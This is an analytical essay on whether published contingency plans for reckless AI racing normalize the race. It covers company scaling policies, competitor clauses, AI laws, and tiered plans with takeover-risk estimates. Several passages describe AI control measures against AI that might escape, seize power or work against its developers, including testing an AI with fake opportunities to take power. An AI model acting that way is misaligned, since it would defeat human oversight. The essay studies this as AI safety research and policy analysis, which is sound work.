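# The argument that contingency plans for reckless AI development normalize racing

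## What the argument claims

In the debate over advanced artificial intelligence (AI), a contingency plan is a published account of what to do about AI risk if developers race and coordination fails. Racing means developing more capable AI as fast as possible for fear that a rival will get there first. The race that worries people most is the one to superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks and might permanently escape human control. Many people with this worry would like governments to bind the leading developers to a slower pace. A contingency plan is meant for a low-coordination world, where no binding agreement slows those developers.

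Halt advocates want developers to stop work on superintelligence at least until someone can show that it is safe. They often distrust contingency plans for reckless development. They suspect that an expert who explains how to live with a race helps make it look acceptable, and so makes it harder to stop. This harm is called normalization, a change in what people regard as ordinary or acceptable.

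Both sides agree that the race is real, as do many of the people involved in it. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs "seems absurd" once one understands the stakes. The same year, 1,224 employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter about the "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, endorsed their request that the US government support tools for pacing AI development.

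### Ten people in a careless company

Independent researchers write many of the contingency plans. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published AI 2040, a ranked set of options, in July 2026. Companies publish safety plans too. Google published one in April 2025, and Anthropic has a safety policy, though in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause even if other companies did not.

For example, Buck Shlegeris (2025) imagines in *Ten people on the inside* an AI company that pays lip service to risk in general but does not take seriously the danger that its own systems might work against it. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they turn out to be untrustworthy. In his scenario, ten employees do take the danger seriously. They have little political capital, so they must make it easier for the company to let them carry on than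 to fire them. They might have 3% of the company's computing budget. Whatever they install must require few resources and be easy to comply with, because colleagues will undo anything that gets in the way of their own work.

Within those limits, the ten have three jobs. They gather concrete evidence of risk to try to persuade others to act on it. They add safeguards that make an AI less likely to escape or cause some other large problem. And they do alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, until they have a model they would be as comfortable as possible deferring to. Sympathizers outside the company help by doing research that the ten can import. Shlegeris dislikes this scenario, which he calls "scarily plausible". He wrote about it because he thought too much safety planning assumed a responsible developer with a substantial lead.

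He never recommends recklessness. But one commenter asked whether the post implied that fewer safety people should quit leading developers in protest, and another answered that it seemed to. A third, who had talked to many people leaving such companies, usually advised them against it if the company had very few safety staff. This may well be good advice, but it is also a small example of what halt advocates fear, because within a few comments a plan for coping with a careless developer had become a reason not to quit in protest.

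### The premises

Halt advocates seldom set their argument out whole. It turns up in comment threads, interviews and quarrels about who works where, and a complete version needs four premises:

1. Whoever publishes a contingency plan presents reckless development as an expected condition with a workable response.
2. The plan's audiences (developers' staff, officials, funders and the public) draw conclusions from that.
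3. Those conclusions make racing cheaper or coordination less likely.
4. The loss exceeds the plan's benefit.

A plan is "workable" here if it gives people something to do, whether or not it would save them. Going fast becomes "cheaper" mainly in non-financial ways, such as when a developer loses fewer staff to protest, recruits idealists more easily or faces lighter regulation. Coordination becomes less likely when political will falls, that is, when governments, companies and the public become less willing to make sacrifices to reduce AI risk.

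People who agree on all of the psychology can still disagree about whether the loss exceeds the benefit. The loss is the amount by which the plan lowers the chance of an agreement, multiplied by the harm the agreement would have prevented, plus the harm from any extra speed in the race. The benefit is the harm the plan prevents if the race goes ahead. Someone who gives an agreement almost no chance will think the plan can't lower that chance by much. Several of Shlegeris's readers came close to thinking that the ten insiders would achieve nothing, which would make the benefit small. One of them held that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work undisturbed, and guessed that the ten would get about 0.3% of the company's computing power, a tenth of Shlegeris's figure, but still thought the ten could do useful work with it.

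### Three routes from a plan to a conclusion

Halt advocates point to at least three ways that a plan for what to do in a race might contribute to the race. A plan can contribute in one of these ways without the others.

One claim is that contingency plans lower the standard of acceptable conduct. Shlegeris remarks that ten worried employees are much better than zero. That is hard to dispute, but measured against zero, ten can start to look like an achievement, when by a stricter standard it would be a scandal. Some halt advocates want to attach shame to the work instead. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working* in the industry attributes the lack of shame to fellow feeling between people who fear AI and people who build it, since they share friends, houses and habits of mind. A plan might also raise the standard. In *Introducing Plan A*, the blogger Scott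 Alexander, who did some of the writing for AI 2040, urges readers to compare other plans with Plan A and demand better where they fall short.

Another route is credibility transfer, the trust a developer gains because respected safety researchers work for it, advise it or plan around it. Critics call the deliberate exploitation of this trust "safetywashing". Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* quotes Felix De Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US, who complains that some people in AI safety still sort the companies into good guys and bad guys although all of them are in the same race. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that a developer that can point to its alignment work may escape stricter safety mandates and may attract talented engineers who want to do good. But a contingency plan can have this effect only if it makes a developer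 look good. The company in Shlegeris's story is unnamed and behaves badly, so it is difficult to see which real developer could gain credibility from it. A plan that casts a named company as the responsible one is more exposed to the charge.

The remaining route is the belief that a halt is unrealistic. Doubts about a halt are much older than the plans of 2025 and 2026. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* summarizes an earlier list by Alexander of reasons to dislike the idea, one of which is that restraint would fall mostly on the most careful companies and let the reckless ones reach advanced AI first. The halt advocate adds that believing a halt is unrealistic can be self-fulfilling. For example, in a comment on Bagiński and Buteau's *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, an employee who works on making Anthropic's models more capable wrote that a global moratorium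 of a few decades would be a substantial improvement on the present course. The employee would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other companies felt the same and the opponent were not a "defect-bot", a player that betrays its partner whatever the partner does. If many employees at many companies reason this way, each stays because of a guess about the rest, and anything that confirms the guess keeps them all in their jobs.

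A commenter in the same thread, who had written a book in favor of a global stop, extended the point to governments. The commenter argued that officials look to the developers' own scientists for a sign of danger, hear cheerful talk about alignment, and conclude that the scientists "think that the race is okay". The commenter reported hearing this sort of response from several elected officials. This is some evidence that audiences do draw conclusions, though it comes from an interested party and concerns what companies leave unsaid. A Google DeepMind researcher replied that a ban was not remotely feasible politically. This researcher thought a few more voices would not matter when the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton was already sounding the alarm and company heads were not asking for a stop. The researcher would also be shocked if more than 50 employees out of thousands called for one. The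 2026 letter had 1,224 signers, but they asked for the means to slow down later, not for a slowdown now, so it does not refute the researcher's guess about outright calls for a stop.

Most of these complaints are about what people leave unsaid, so applying them to contingency plans requires a further claim. A researcher who says on a podcast that alignment is going well, but never says that the race is mad, leaves a false impression. That objection doesn't apply to a planner who first says that a halt would be better and then explains what to do without one. If the planner still does harm, it must be because readers remember the plan and forget that the planner preferred a halt.

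Normalization differs from moral hazard, in which people take more risks because they feel protected from the results, as a driver with generous insurance may drive faster. Normalization requires only that people come to regard racing as ordinary, which can happen even if everybody knows the plan would protect nobody.

### Four targets

Advocates of a halt raise versions of this objection against four activities: doing the safety work, publishing the plan, working for a developer and endorsing the developer. The same person often does several of these, which is perhaps why disputes about them get mixed up. An argument against one does not necessarily apply to the others.

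The premises above apply most directly to publishing a contingency plan, because they concern what audiences conclude from it. Shlegeris could have sent his advice privately to ten suitable people, and the safety work would have gone ahead with no effect on public standards. Secrecy would have had a drawback, though, because his scheme relies on outsiders who know what research the ten can use.

Objections to safety work often turn out to be about something other than the work itself, such as who controls it. In an interview with Liron Shapira, published as *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, PauseAI US executive director Holly Elmore complains that technical safety researchers either work for AI companies or depend on them for access to the models. She wants external regulation and real accountability so that researchers can work on the problem properly. A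 researcher with guaranteed independent access could accept her whole argument and continue the work.

Taking a job with an AI developer raises concerns unrelated to contingency plans. *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* gives several, including that alignment techniques can help a company build more useful products and that colleagues who hear about research into dangerous capabilities may feel inspired to build them. If these concerns are right, they count against joining OpenAI but don't give Shlegeris, who writes from outside the developers, a reason to stop publishing.

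It is hard to say when working for a developer amounts to endorsing it. Bagiński and Buteau think people can do one without the other. They would praise those who join a developer while publicly condemning the race, and would be deeply skeptical of those who join and keep quiet. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, fits the first description. He signed the 2026 petition "Pacing the Frontier" and compared the coming explosion in machine intelligence to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. Elmore rejects the distinction: "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic." Her conclusion follows from credibility transfer only if taking the job signals approval strongly enough to outweigh whatever the employee says. That may be true of a famous researcher whose hiring makes the news, but it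 is less plausible for someone known mainly for denouncing the race.

### The planners' reply

The basic defense of contingency plans is a good one. Reckless AI development may happen anyway, and preparing for it does not mean endorsing it. A hospital doesn't endorse shootings by training its surgeons to treat gunshot wounds, and it shouldn't close its trauma ward to show that it disapproves of them.

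The answer is stronger because even people working to avoid the bad world think it is likely. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, praised AI 2040's preferred option, a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, but also said it "isn't likely to happen", as Mowshowitz records in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. If the best plan will probably fail, someone should plan for what to do afterward, and people tend to put that off. One of Shlegeris's readers had argued for years that AI matching human abilities would arrive between 2026 and 2028, and complained that others kept planning for the 2030s because the near future was harder to plan for. Such planning can even help bring about a halt, since a reluctant government would need to see the evidence of danger that the ten insiders collect.

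Some halt advocates grant much of this. In 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark divided AI safety into a camp that would race to superintelligence safely and a camp that would not race at all. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, a response to him by a pessimist about alignment who was moving into work on stopping the race, denies that such work is opposed to efforts to survive the race. The pessimist complained that far more money goes into surviving the race than into stopping it, and that people who sincerely work on survival share their communities with people who simply want to win, and learn from them to be reluctant to say in public that stopping would be good.

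The reply shows that the planners don't approve of the race, and it strengthens the case that their plans do good. It doesn't answer the claim about audiences, because an author's intentions don't determine how readers respond to a plan. The reader who wondered about resignations, for example, had understood Shlegeris correctly. But the halt advocate's case is also weakened because, by late 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist and more than a thousand employees of the leading companies had publicly described the race. A plan can be blamed only for what it adds to the impression people already get from the race itself.

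## Company safety plans and competitor clauses, 2022 to 2025

Some of the people most opposed to racing once complained that AI companies published too few plans. In 2022 OpenAI released *Our approach to alignment research*, a plan to use relatively unaligned AI systems to help align AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rejected the approach, but their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote a post on their behalf offering "strong support" for OpenAI's decision to publish the plan and challenging Anthropic and DeepMind to do the same. Yudkowsky's impression was that neither company had a plan, even a secret one. One reader doubted that the companies had thought so little about strategy, and thought it more likely that they had no agreed view or had never written one down.

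Yudkowsky and Soares wanted companies to write down their plans, though they did not expect events to follow them. Writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, so people can notice when two of them conflict or new evidence has overturned one. Outsiders can then argue about the plan, and companies might compete to have the most sensible one. A company could blur sensitive details and leave branches open for questions it expected to settle later, but it had to offer something more concrete than a promise to be conscientious about safety once it had built a machine as capable as a person.

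A critic can support publishing a safety plan without approving of it, because a bad plan is easier to challenge when it is public. Yudkowsky's support for publication is therefore consistent with his calls for a complete shutdown of advanced AI development, for which he soon became one of the best-known advocates. However, his case for publication assumes that readers will look for mistakes. A busy official or a job applicant may not read the plan, and may take its existence as a sign that the company has the problem under control.

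### Promises with conditions

The plans of 2023 were more demanding than OpenAI's essay because they included circumstances in which a company would stop. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) set out the template for them. METR, then called ARC Evals, is a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Under such a policy, a company names a capability and promises to have a specific safeguard in place if a model reaches it. If the company can't provide the safeguard, it stops deploying the model, or stops building more capable ones, until it can.

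METR illustrated the idea with biological weapons. If tests showed that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the necessary laboratory work, a developer that could not reliably keep users from getting this help would have to withhold the model, even from its own staff. If the developer could not protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, from theft, it would have to secure them as well as it could and develop no further models with such abilities until its security improved. For an AI that might cause human extinction or automate AI research, adequate protection might require scientific advances whose timing nobody can predict, so METR thought a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

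Anthropic issued the first Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, if a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide at once, the company would first try interim measures that gave the same level of assurance. If it could not put those in place, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the missing safeguards were for security, delete the weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the required security was in place. Anthropic expected that the harshest steps "should rarely be necessary".

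A conditional policy lets people postpone a disagreement. Someone who expects disaster soon and someone who thinks the worry is premature can both support the policy, since each expects the test results to prove them right. METR presented this as a main attraction. But under the policy, the company continues development in the meantime. A halt advocate who thinks the tests will miss something important, or that the next model could already be too dangerous, concedes a great deal by agreeing to wait for the results.

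### METR's exception for competitors

METR shared the old worry that restraint would hold back only careful developers, and thought that conditional policies might even increase risk in this way. It therefore suggested that companies include a competitor clause in their policies, which would let a company proceed without adequate safeguards if its rivals were doing so.

Under METR's strict conditions, a company could invoke the clause only if it believed that the risk from other developers' continued progress was unacceptably high and had exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation. While it went ahead, it would have to keep working with governments on immediate limits for all developers, itself included. It would also have to tell its employees, its board and the state authorities that it was invoking the clause and that its own development was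 "no longer safe". It could not describe the danger as a hypothetical future problem or one that came only from other people's systems. It would be accountable for the decision to proceed.

METR in effect put a small contingency plan for racing inside a policy meant to prevent a race. The exception could well contribute to normalization, since it implies that a careful company may sometimes be right to race. Requiring the company to admit to a government that its work might now cause a catastrophe has the opposite effect. Few boards would want to make that admission, and a government that received it would have a much better reason to intervene. The admission therefore protects political will, and a company that dropped it but kept the permission to race would keep the part that halt advocates fear. METR's version also had gaps, since it did not require the company to tell the public and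 let the company judge whether it had exhausted the alternatives.

### The dispute of 2023

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy, argued in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) that companies' conditional promises could grow into law. Companies would first commit to stop if tests produced certain results. Governments would see the system working and turn it into binding regulation. Researchers would meanwhile learn to check a model's intentions by examining its inner workings, and regulators would require that check for any model that might be able to seize control. A company that failed the check could not proceed until it understood its model.

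Hubinger thought this could work because companies give up future profits more readily than present ones, and because governments know how to deal with a reckless 20% of an industry once the other 80% has accepted a standard. He welcomed campaigns for a pause but found their demand too vague to enact, since the campaigners could not say when the pause should end. He suggested that even people who wanted a complete stop would do best to ask for an RSP with thresholds nobody could meet.

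Holden Karnofsky, who worked at the funder Open Philanthropy and had helped METR frame the idea of a responsible scaling policy (RSP), wanted more than an RSP. In *We're Not Ready* (2023), he wrote that if everyone shared his views, there would be an immediate global pause covering larger models, better algorithms and more of the specialized hardware. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI at between 10% and 90% if developers built very powerful systems soon and on the current path. But he feared that campaigning for a pause would produce a partial one. If regulators banned large training runs while chips and algorithms kept improving, for example, progress might be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He expected many more people to agree on conditions for pausing than on pausing immediately, and he stressed that agreeing on some conditions does not rule out others. Karnofsky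 disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her, and one reader wondered how much this had influenced his conclusion.

Connor Leahy of the AI company Conjecture and his colleague Gabriel Alfour thought this sort of moderation was doing damage. Leahy and Alfour (2023) wrote that too many of the investors, politicians and AI safety community members they had talked to believed development should stop, but judged a stop infeasible and argued for something milder without saying what they really thought. They called this lying. They complained that audiences kept telling them they were a minority and that most safety experts saw an acceptable way to continue. The racing companies, they said, used this against them. Leahy and Alfour accused Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher whom METR credited with much of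 the thinking behind responsible scaling policies (RSPs), of the "loudest silence", and said that others were using his idea to make the race look safe.

This is first-hand testimony that published plans changed what listeners concluded, but the people giving it were also trying to win the argument, and they named none of the investors or politicians. Some support comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who discussed his company's new policy on a podcast in October 2023. A commenter on Hubinger's post transcribed the passage. Amodei placed building as fast as possible at one extreme and an outright pause at the other. He had some sympathy with the people who wanted to pause, but said that their position "doesn't make much sense to me either". Describing the alternatives this way makes a conditional policy look moderate, even though Karnofsky, one of its chief promoters, favored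 the supposedly extreme option of a pause.

The charge of lying was weaker. One of Leahy and Alfour's readers pointed out that a person who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour may honestly campaign for $15, so long as they don't hide their preference. Another asked whether most people at the organizations in question believed that all progress should stop. Several of the accused also stated their views publicly that month. Christiano wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023) that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation. Karnofsky published his support for a pause, admitting that people might otherwise mistake his lack of advocacy for opposition. After that, he could not fairly be accused of concealment, but a politician who hears of the policy and never reads the blog post may still get the wrong impression.

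Readers of METR's original page on RSPs worried that people would see RSPs as a good substitute for regulation, or conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate global pause. On October 26, 2023, METR revised the page to say that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. Leahy and Alfour had objected to its description of RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing, and the revised page does not contain the phrase. Organizations can correct a misleading impression when somebody complains, although a correction made a month later will miss some of the first readers.

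Commenters on Hubinger's post worried more specifically about officials. One feared that RSPs would "bake in (and legitimise)" the assumption that the next, larger models posed almost no risk of extinction. Another feared policies that looked adequate to a government but were not, and considered these worse than plainly inadequate ones. Hubinger shared this fear but thought good advocacy could still get strong policies from both companies and governments.

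Another commenter, a critic of RSPs, argued that METR and Anthropic should have admitted that the field was immature and that voluntary commitments were clearly insufficient, and asked for government intervention. They could then have offered their best guesses about what to do if no regulation came and the race went on. The commenter was therefore asking for a contingency plan, and objected that METR and Anthropic had presented RSPs as a route to success when they should have been a fallback.

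By early 2025, Hubinger's approach looked less promising to a commenter who had found the post mostly reasonable. The commenter saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt a decent policy before very powerful AI arrived. Even Anthropic had not settled the safeguards for its next level of danger about a year and a half after its first RSP. The commenter also doubted that American regulators would make such policies mandatory in time.

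### What the companies wrote

Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted a competitor clause, and both clauses are weaker than METR's in some respects. Anthropic's is in a footnote to section 7.1.7 of the RSP, which covers changes to the policy. It applies if another developer passes, or is about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so poses a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasons that its own contribution to the danger would then be small, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

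A commenter on Hubinger's post saw this as a reversal. In the first RSP, Anthropic had written that catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make the same risk acceptable in its own. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state heading recklessly for catastrophe. Version 2, which took effect in October 2024, replaced the rogue state with any frontier developer. It also gave Anthropic more room to decide whether a model had reached a threshold. A critic quoted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* complained that the company no longer fixed its tests in advance, so employees would design them as they went along and send the results to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model. Anthropic's reason was that fixed tests go out of date and can miss new risks. This is fair, but both the rule and the exception now depend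 heavily on the company's judgment.

OpenAI's clause is harder to invoke. Under version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, the company must rigorously confirm, not just forecast, that another developer has built or released a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. It may then lower its own safeguards only if it judges that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to prove it, which OpenAI says is meant to prevent "a race to the bottom on safety".

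The last condition slows a race to the bottom but doesn't prevent one. If safeguards were scored from 0 to 10, and OpenAI stood at 8 when a rival released a dangerous model at 4, OpenAI could drop to 5. If the rival later fell to 2, OpenAI could drop to 3, and at each step it could truthfully say that it was the more careful company. The requirement that overall risk not rise meaningfully does little to stop this, because the worse the rival behaves, the less difference OpenAI's own conduct seems to make. Anthropic's reasoning has the same flaw, and its clause doesn't require the company to keep stronger safeguards than its rivals. If several companies reason this way, each can call its own contribution to the risk small while the total risk grows.

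METR also wanted a company to say that its own development was no longer safe, but the companies promised to admit less. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the general level of risk and its share in it, and OpenAI promised to acknowledge publicly that it had made an adjustment. Neither kept METR's condition that a company first exhaust the alternatives, though Anthropic promised to lobby for regulation once it had lowered its safeguards. Blaming METR for this would go too far, because a company's lawyers would probably have wanted an exit clause whether or not a nonprofit had suggested one. But METR's proposal made such a clause part of good practice, and the companies did not adopt all the conditions meant to discourage its use.

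OpenAI's announcement also shows how a clause's conditions can get less attention than the permission it gives. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* first says that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and then gives the conditions. Fortune (2025) reported that criticism of the clause centered on the opening sentence, which was the one people quoted, though critics may have read the conditions and found them unconvincing.

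Google DeepMind has been less definite. In the February 2025 version of its framework, it warned that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. This is broader than the other two clauses because it doesn't require a rival to have done anything dangerous and imposes no duty to announce a change. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been current since April 17, 2026. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes in its summary, *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, that the framework acknowledges the security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them broadly. This may be true, since a thief who can't steal one company's model may steal another's, but a competitor clause follows from the same premise. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety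 Framework v3.1*, describes the new version as an improvement that still relies on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

Anthropic's footnote, which covered an unlikely event, is no longer in force. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and dropped its promise to pause alone. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from July 8, has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

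### From company policy to law

In *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky considered the risk that governments would write RSPs into law and go no further, and judged it fairly low. He expected that if there was strong political support for tougher rules, legislators would treat the industry's policies as a minimum. If there wasn't, he thought industry standards that at least included conditional pauses would be a major benefit. Laws in California, New York and the European Union have since tested this reasoning.

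METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published policies, including the three companies above as well as Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research center GovAI, such policies served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In it, each company must explain how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assesses its models against them and chooses safeguards. The law defines a catastrophe as, roughly, a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. It does not set a probability of catastrophe at which a company must stop. Companies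 choose their own thresholds and can change them if they publish the new framework and their reasons within 30 days. A violation can cost up to $1 million.

SB 53 therefore makes companies keep their promises, as critics of voluntary promises had long wanted, but it does not determine what those promises should be. A company that invokes a competitor clause in its framework and meets the clause's conditions is complying with the framework. The law may even encourage vaguer promises, because a company that promises little has less to violate.

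New York's legislature tried to go further with the RAISE Act, passed in June 2025, which would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban set no numerical limit, but a court could have applied it regardless of the company's own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendments removed the ban and brought the text close to California's.

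The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to a conditional pause. Developers may sign it to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must first reduce the risks, and it may have to restrict the model or withdraw it from the market. This follows the logic of the 2023 policies but adds oversight by a European regulator. However, Measure 4.1 leaves each company to define and justify its own criteria for acceptable risk. The regulator can challenge a poor justification, but the Code sets no common limit for all developers. The Code overlaps enough with company practice that METR could combine the two in a template for developers, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025),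 which draws primarily on the Code and secondarily on METR's survey of company policies.

Published plans became standard in the sense that these laws expect a large developer to have one. None of the three sets an acceptable level of risk. The European Code requires a developer to stop when the risk fails the developer's own test, while the American laws mainly require it to publish a framework and follow it. Karnofsky's optimism was only partly justified, because the industry's policies became something like a minimum that companies can lower themselves.

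It is harder to say whether the plans crowded out anything stricter. In 2024, California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. In both California and New York, legislators had voted for an outside standard of acceptable risk and a governor had refused it. Newsom and Hochul faced heavy industry lobbying and might have refused even if no company had published a safety policy. In that case, the policies gave each state a law it would otherwise have lacked. Advocates of a halt can answer that a governor can more easily reject a strict bill when a milder one is available and the leading companies already do most of what the milder one requires.

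## Plans ranked by political will, and when publishing one does net harm

Laws that let companies decide how much risk is acceptable rely on the companies' judgment, but people who work on AI risk can misjudge this too. *The current alignment plan, and how we might improve it* (2023) is the transcript of a talk Buck Shlegeris gave at an effective altruism conference earlier that year, posted with a preface about what he now regretted. He thought there was roughly a 10–20% chance that AI would take over if companies built extremely powerful AI within ten years and followed the sort of plan he had described. He called this risk totally unacceptable and said his attitude in the talk now seemed "way too blasé".

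The talk was about an imaginary company, Magma, on the verge of building AI that would transform the world. Someone else's AI may cause a catastrophe if Magma makes no use of its own, but Magma's AI may seize power if the company uses it as freely as possible. Shlegeris suggested putting the AI to work on problems such as safety research and computer security while other AIs helped people check its output. Magma would also keep giving the AI fake opportunities to seize power, to see whether it took them. He said the situation did not seem clearly fine, but seemed "maybe okay".

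His estimate of the danger had once been much higher, so 10–20% felt low. He also spent a lot of time arguing with people far more pessimistic than he was, and had slipped into telling them that a plan was more likely to work than they thought. He saw his job as helping developers make the best of whatever situation they were in, and left it to others to keep them out of bad ones. He noticed the mistake mostly by talking to Ryan Greenblatt and to Beth Barnes, who was developing AI company safety standards that such a plan would probably not meet.

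This is a clear case of normalization in one person. Shlegeris knew roughly how dangerous his plan was, but the risk had stopped bothering him. The case is weaker evidence about how contingency plans affect other people, because he wrote the plan himself and mostly blames his earlier pessimism and his debating partners. If he is right, people who thought catastrophe very likely helped make a 10–20% chance of it look good.

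We also can't tell from Shlegeris's confession how the audience responded to the talk, which they heard without the preface. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, had complained that the talk's title made the proposal sound more like a consensus than it was, but he was worried about what people might conclude and didn't report what anyone had concluded. A few conversations seem to have corrected Shlegeris, which suggests that this kind of slip is easy to undo in someone who is well informed and has candid friends, but an official who heard the talk might have lacked both advantages.

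Shlegeris posted the transcript anyway because he thought developers were likely to do something even riskier, and he wanted them to do at least this well. But he also wrote that people worried about a takeover should perhaps aim for enough coordination to lower the chance to about 1%, for example by taking a decade to automate research instead of the year companies might otherwise take.

### From Plan A to Plan E

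Greenblatt later produced a tiered plan, a set of plans ranked by how much political will and lead time each one needs. Lead time is the months or years a developer or country can spend on safety before rivals catch up. An AI-generated abstract of Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) summarizes the tiers roughly as follows:

| Plan | Who is willing to act | What they can spend on safety |
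|---|---|---|
| A | Several countries, cooperating closely | About 10 years |
| B | The US government | 1–3 years of lead time |
| C | The leading AI company | 2–9 months of lead time |
| D | A small team inside a company | A limited share of the computing power |
| E | Almost nobody | Almost nothing |

Greenblatt estimates that the risk of an AI takeover ranges from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. Under Plan C, a company has so little time that it would hand safety work to its AIs quickly and perhaps in a "janky" way. Plan D covers Shlegeris's scenario of ten insiders. Plan E is hardly a plan, since almost nobody is working on the problem and the main task is to increase political will.

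Greenblatt concludes that people should concentrate on Plans C and D, given how likely and how dangerous he thinks each situation is. Improving Plan A helps only if countries cooperate. If cooperation is unlikely, the same effort may prevent more harm by preparing for a worse situation that will probably occur.

Halt advocates can object that ranking plans by political will treats that will as given, when the effort might have gone into building it. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), by the head of the French think tank CeSIA, criticizes Greenblatt's framework for treating political will as "a fixed variable rather than a strategic lever". He admits to having an interest, because his think tank does the sort of advocacy he wants more of.

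Yet he also found the tiers useful. He reports that Greenblatt put the risk under Plan D, roughly today's world, at about 45%, and points out that moving to Plan A would cut it by 84%. He attributes most of that reduction to political will. Greenblatt has since raised his figure for Plan A to about 19%, in connection with AI 2040 and its ranked alternatives, which would make the reduction 58%. Either way, a reader of the list, which includes plans for reckless companies, used it to argue for stronger government action. He was already an advocate, though, so he was perhaps the least likely to draw the conclusion that halt advocates fear.

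A less committed reader could easily repeat Shlegeris's mistake. A 7% chance of an AI takeover is about one in fourteen, not far below the range that Shlegeris had called unacceptable, but it looks wonderful next to 75%.

It is also hard to tell from a plan whether the planner's standards have changed or only the forecast. Magma could give up some efficiency for safety, and Shlegeris assumed that it would handle the problem sensibly. Two years later, he wrote about a company that mostly ignored the problem. *The current bottleneck* quotes him as saying that he has "updated drastically downward" on how much AI companies have the time or appetite to do. His forecast has changed, but he may be as appalled as ever. Someone who reads only the two plans will see that he expects less of companies in the second, and may conclude that expecting less is reasonable.

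### A break-even calculation

A simple calculation shows how much coordination a published plan would have to cost before it did more harm than good. Suppose that:

- *p* is the chance of coordination if nobody publishes the plan
- *c* is the risk of catastrophe with coordination
- *r* is the risk without it
- *d* is the amount by which publishing the plan cuts *r*
- *x* is the amount by which publishing lowers *p*

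If nobody publishes, the total risk is *pc* + (1 − *p*)*r*. If somebody does, it is (*p* − *x*)*c* + (1 − *p* + *x*)(*r* − *d*). As long as racing remains more dangerous than coordination even with the plan's help, publishing does net harm when

*x* > (1 − *p*)*d* / (*r* − *d* − *c*)

The numerator is the plan's benefit, which arises only if coordination would have failed anyway. The denominator is the extra risk to the world if publishing the plan turns coordination into a race.

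The illustrative numbers below take *c* from Greenblatt's original figure for Plan A (7%) and *r* from his figure for Plan E (75%), though many uncoordinated worlds would be less dangerous than Plan E. For *p*, *AI 2040* puts the chance of something like its Plan A at 5–20%, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), so the table covers that range and adds a more hopeful 50%. Each entry in the last two columns is the loss of coordination, in percentage points, above which publishing does more harm than good.

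| Chance of coordination (*p*) | Plan cuts risk by 2 points | Plan cuts risk by 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 | 16.4 |
| 10% | 2.7 | 15.5 |
| 20% | 2.4 | 13.8 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 8.6 |

If the chance of coordination is 10% and a plan cuts the risk by 2 percentage points, publishing the plan does net harm only if it lowers the chance of coordination by more than 2.7 points. That is over a quarter of the original chance, which is a lot for one document. If the chance is 50%, a drop of 1.5 points, or only 3% of the original chance, is enough. The objection to publishing is therefore stronger when coordination is more likely. An essay that did no harm in 2023, when few people in power talked about slowing down, could do harm in late 2026, now that many AI company employees have complained about the race.

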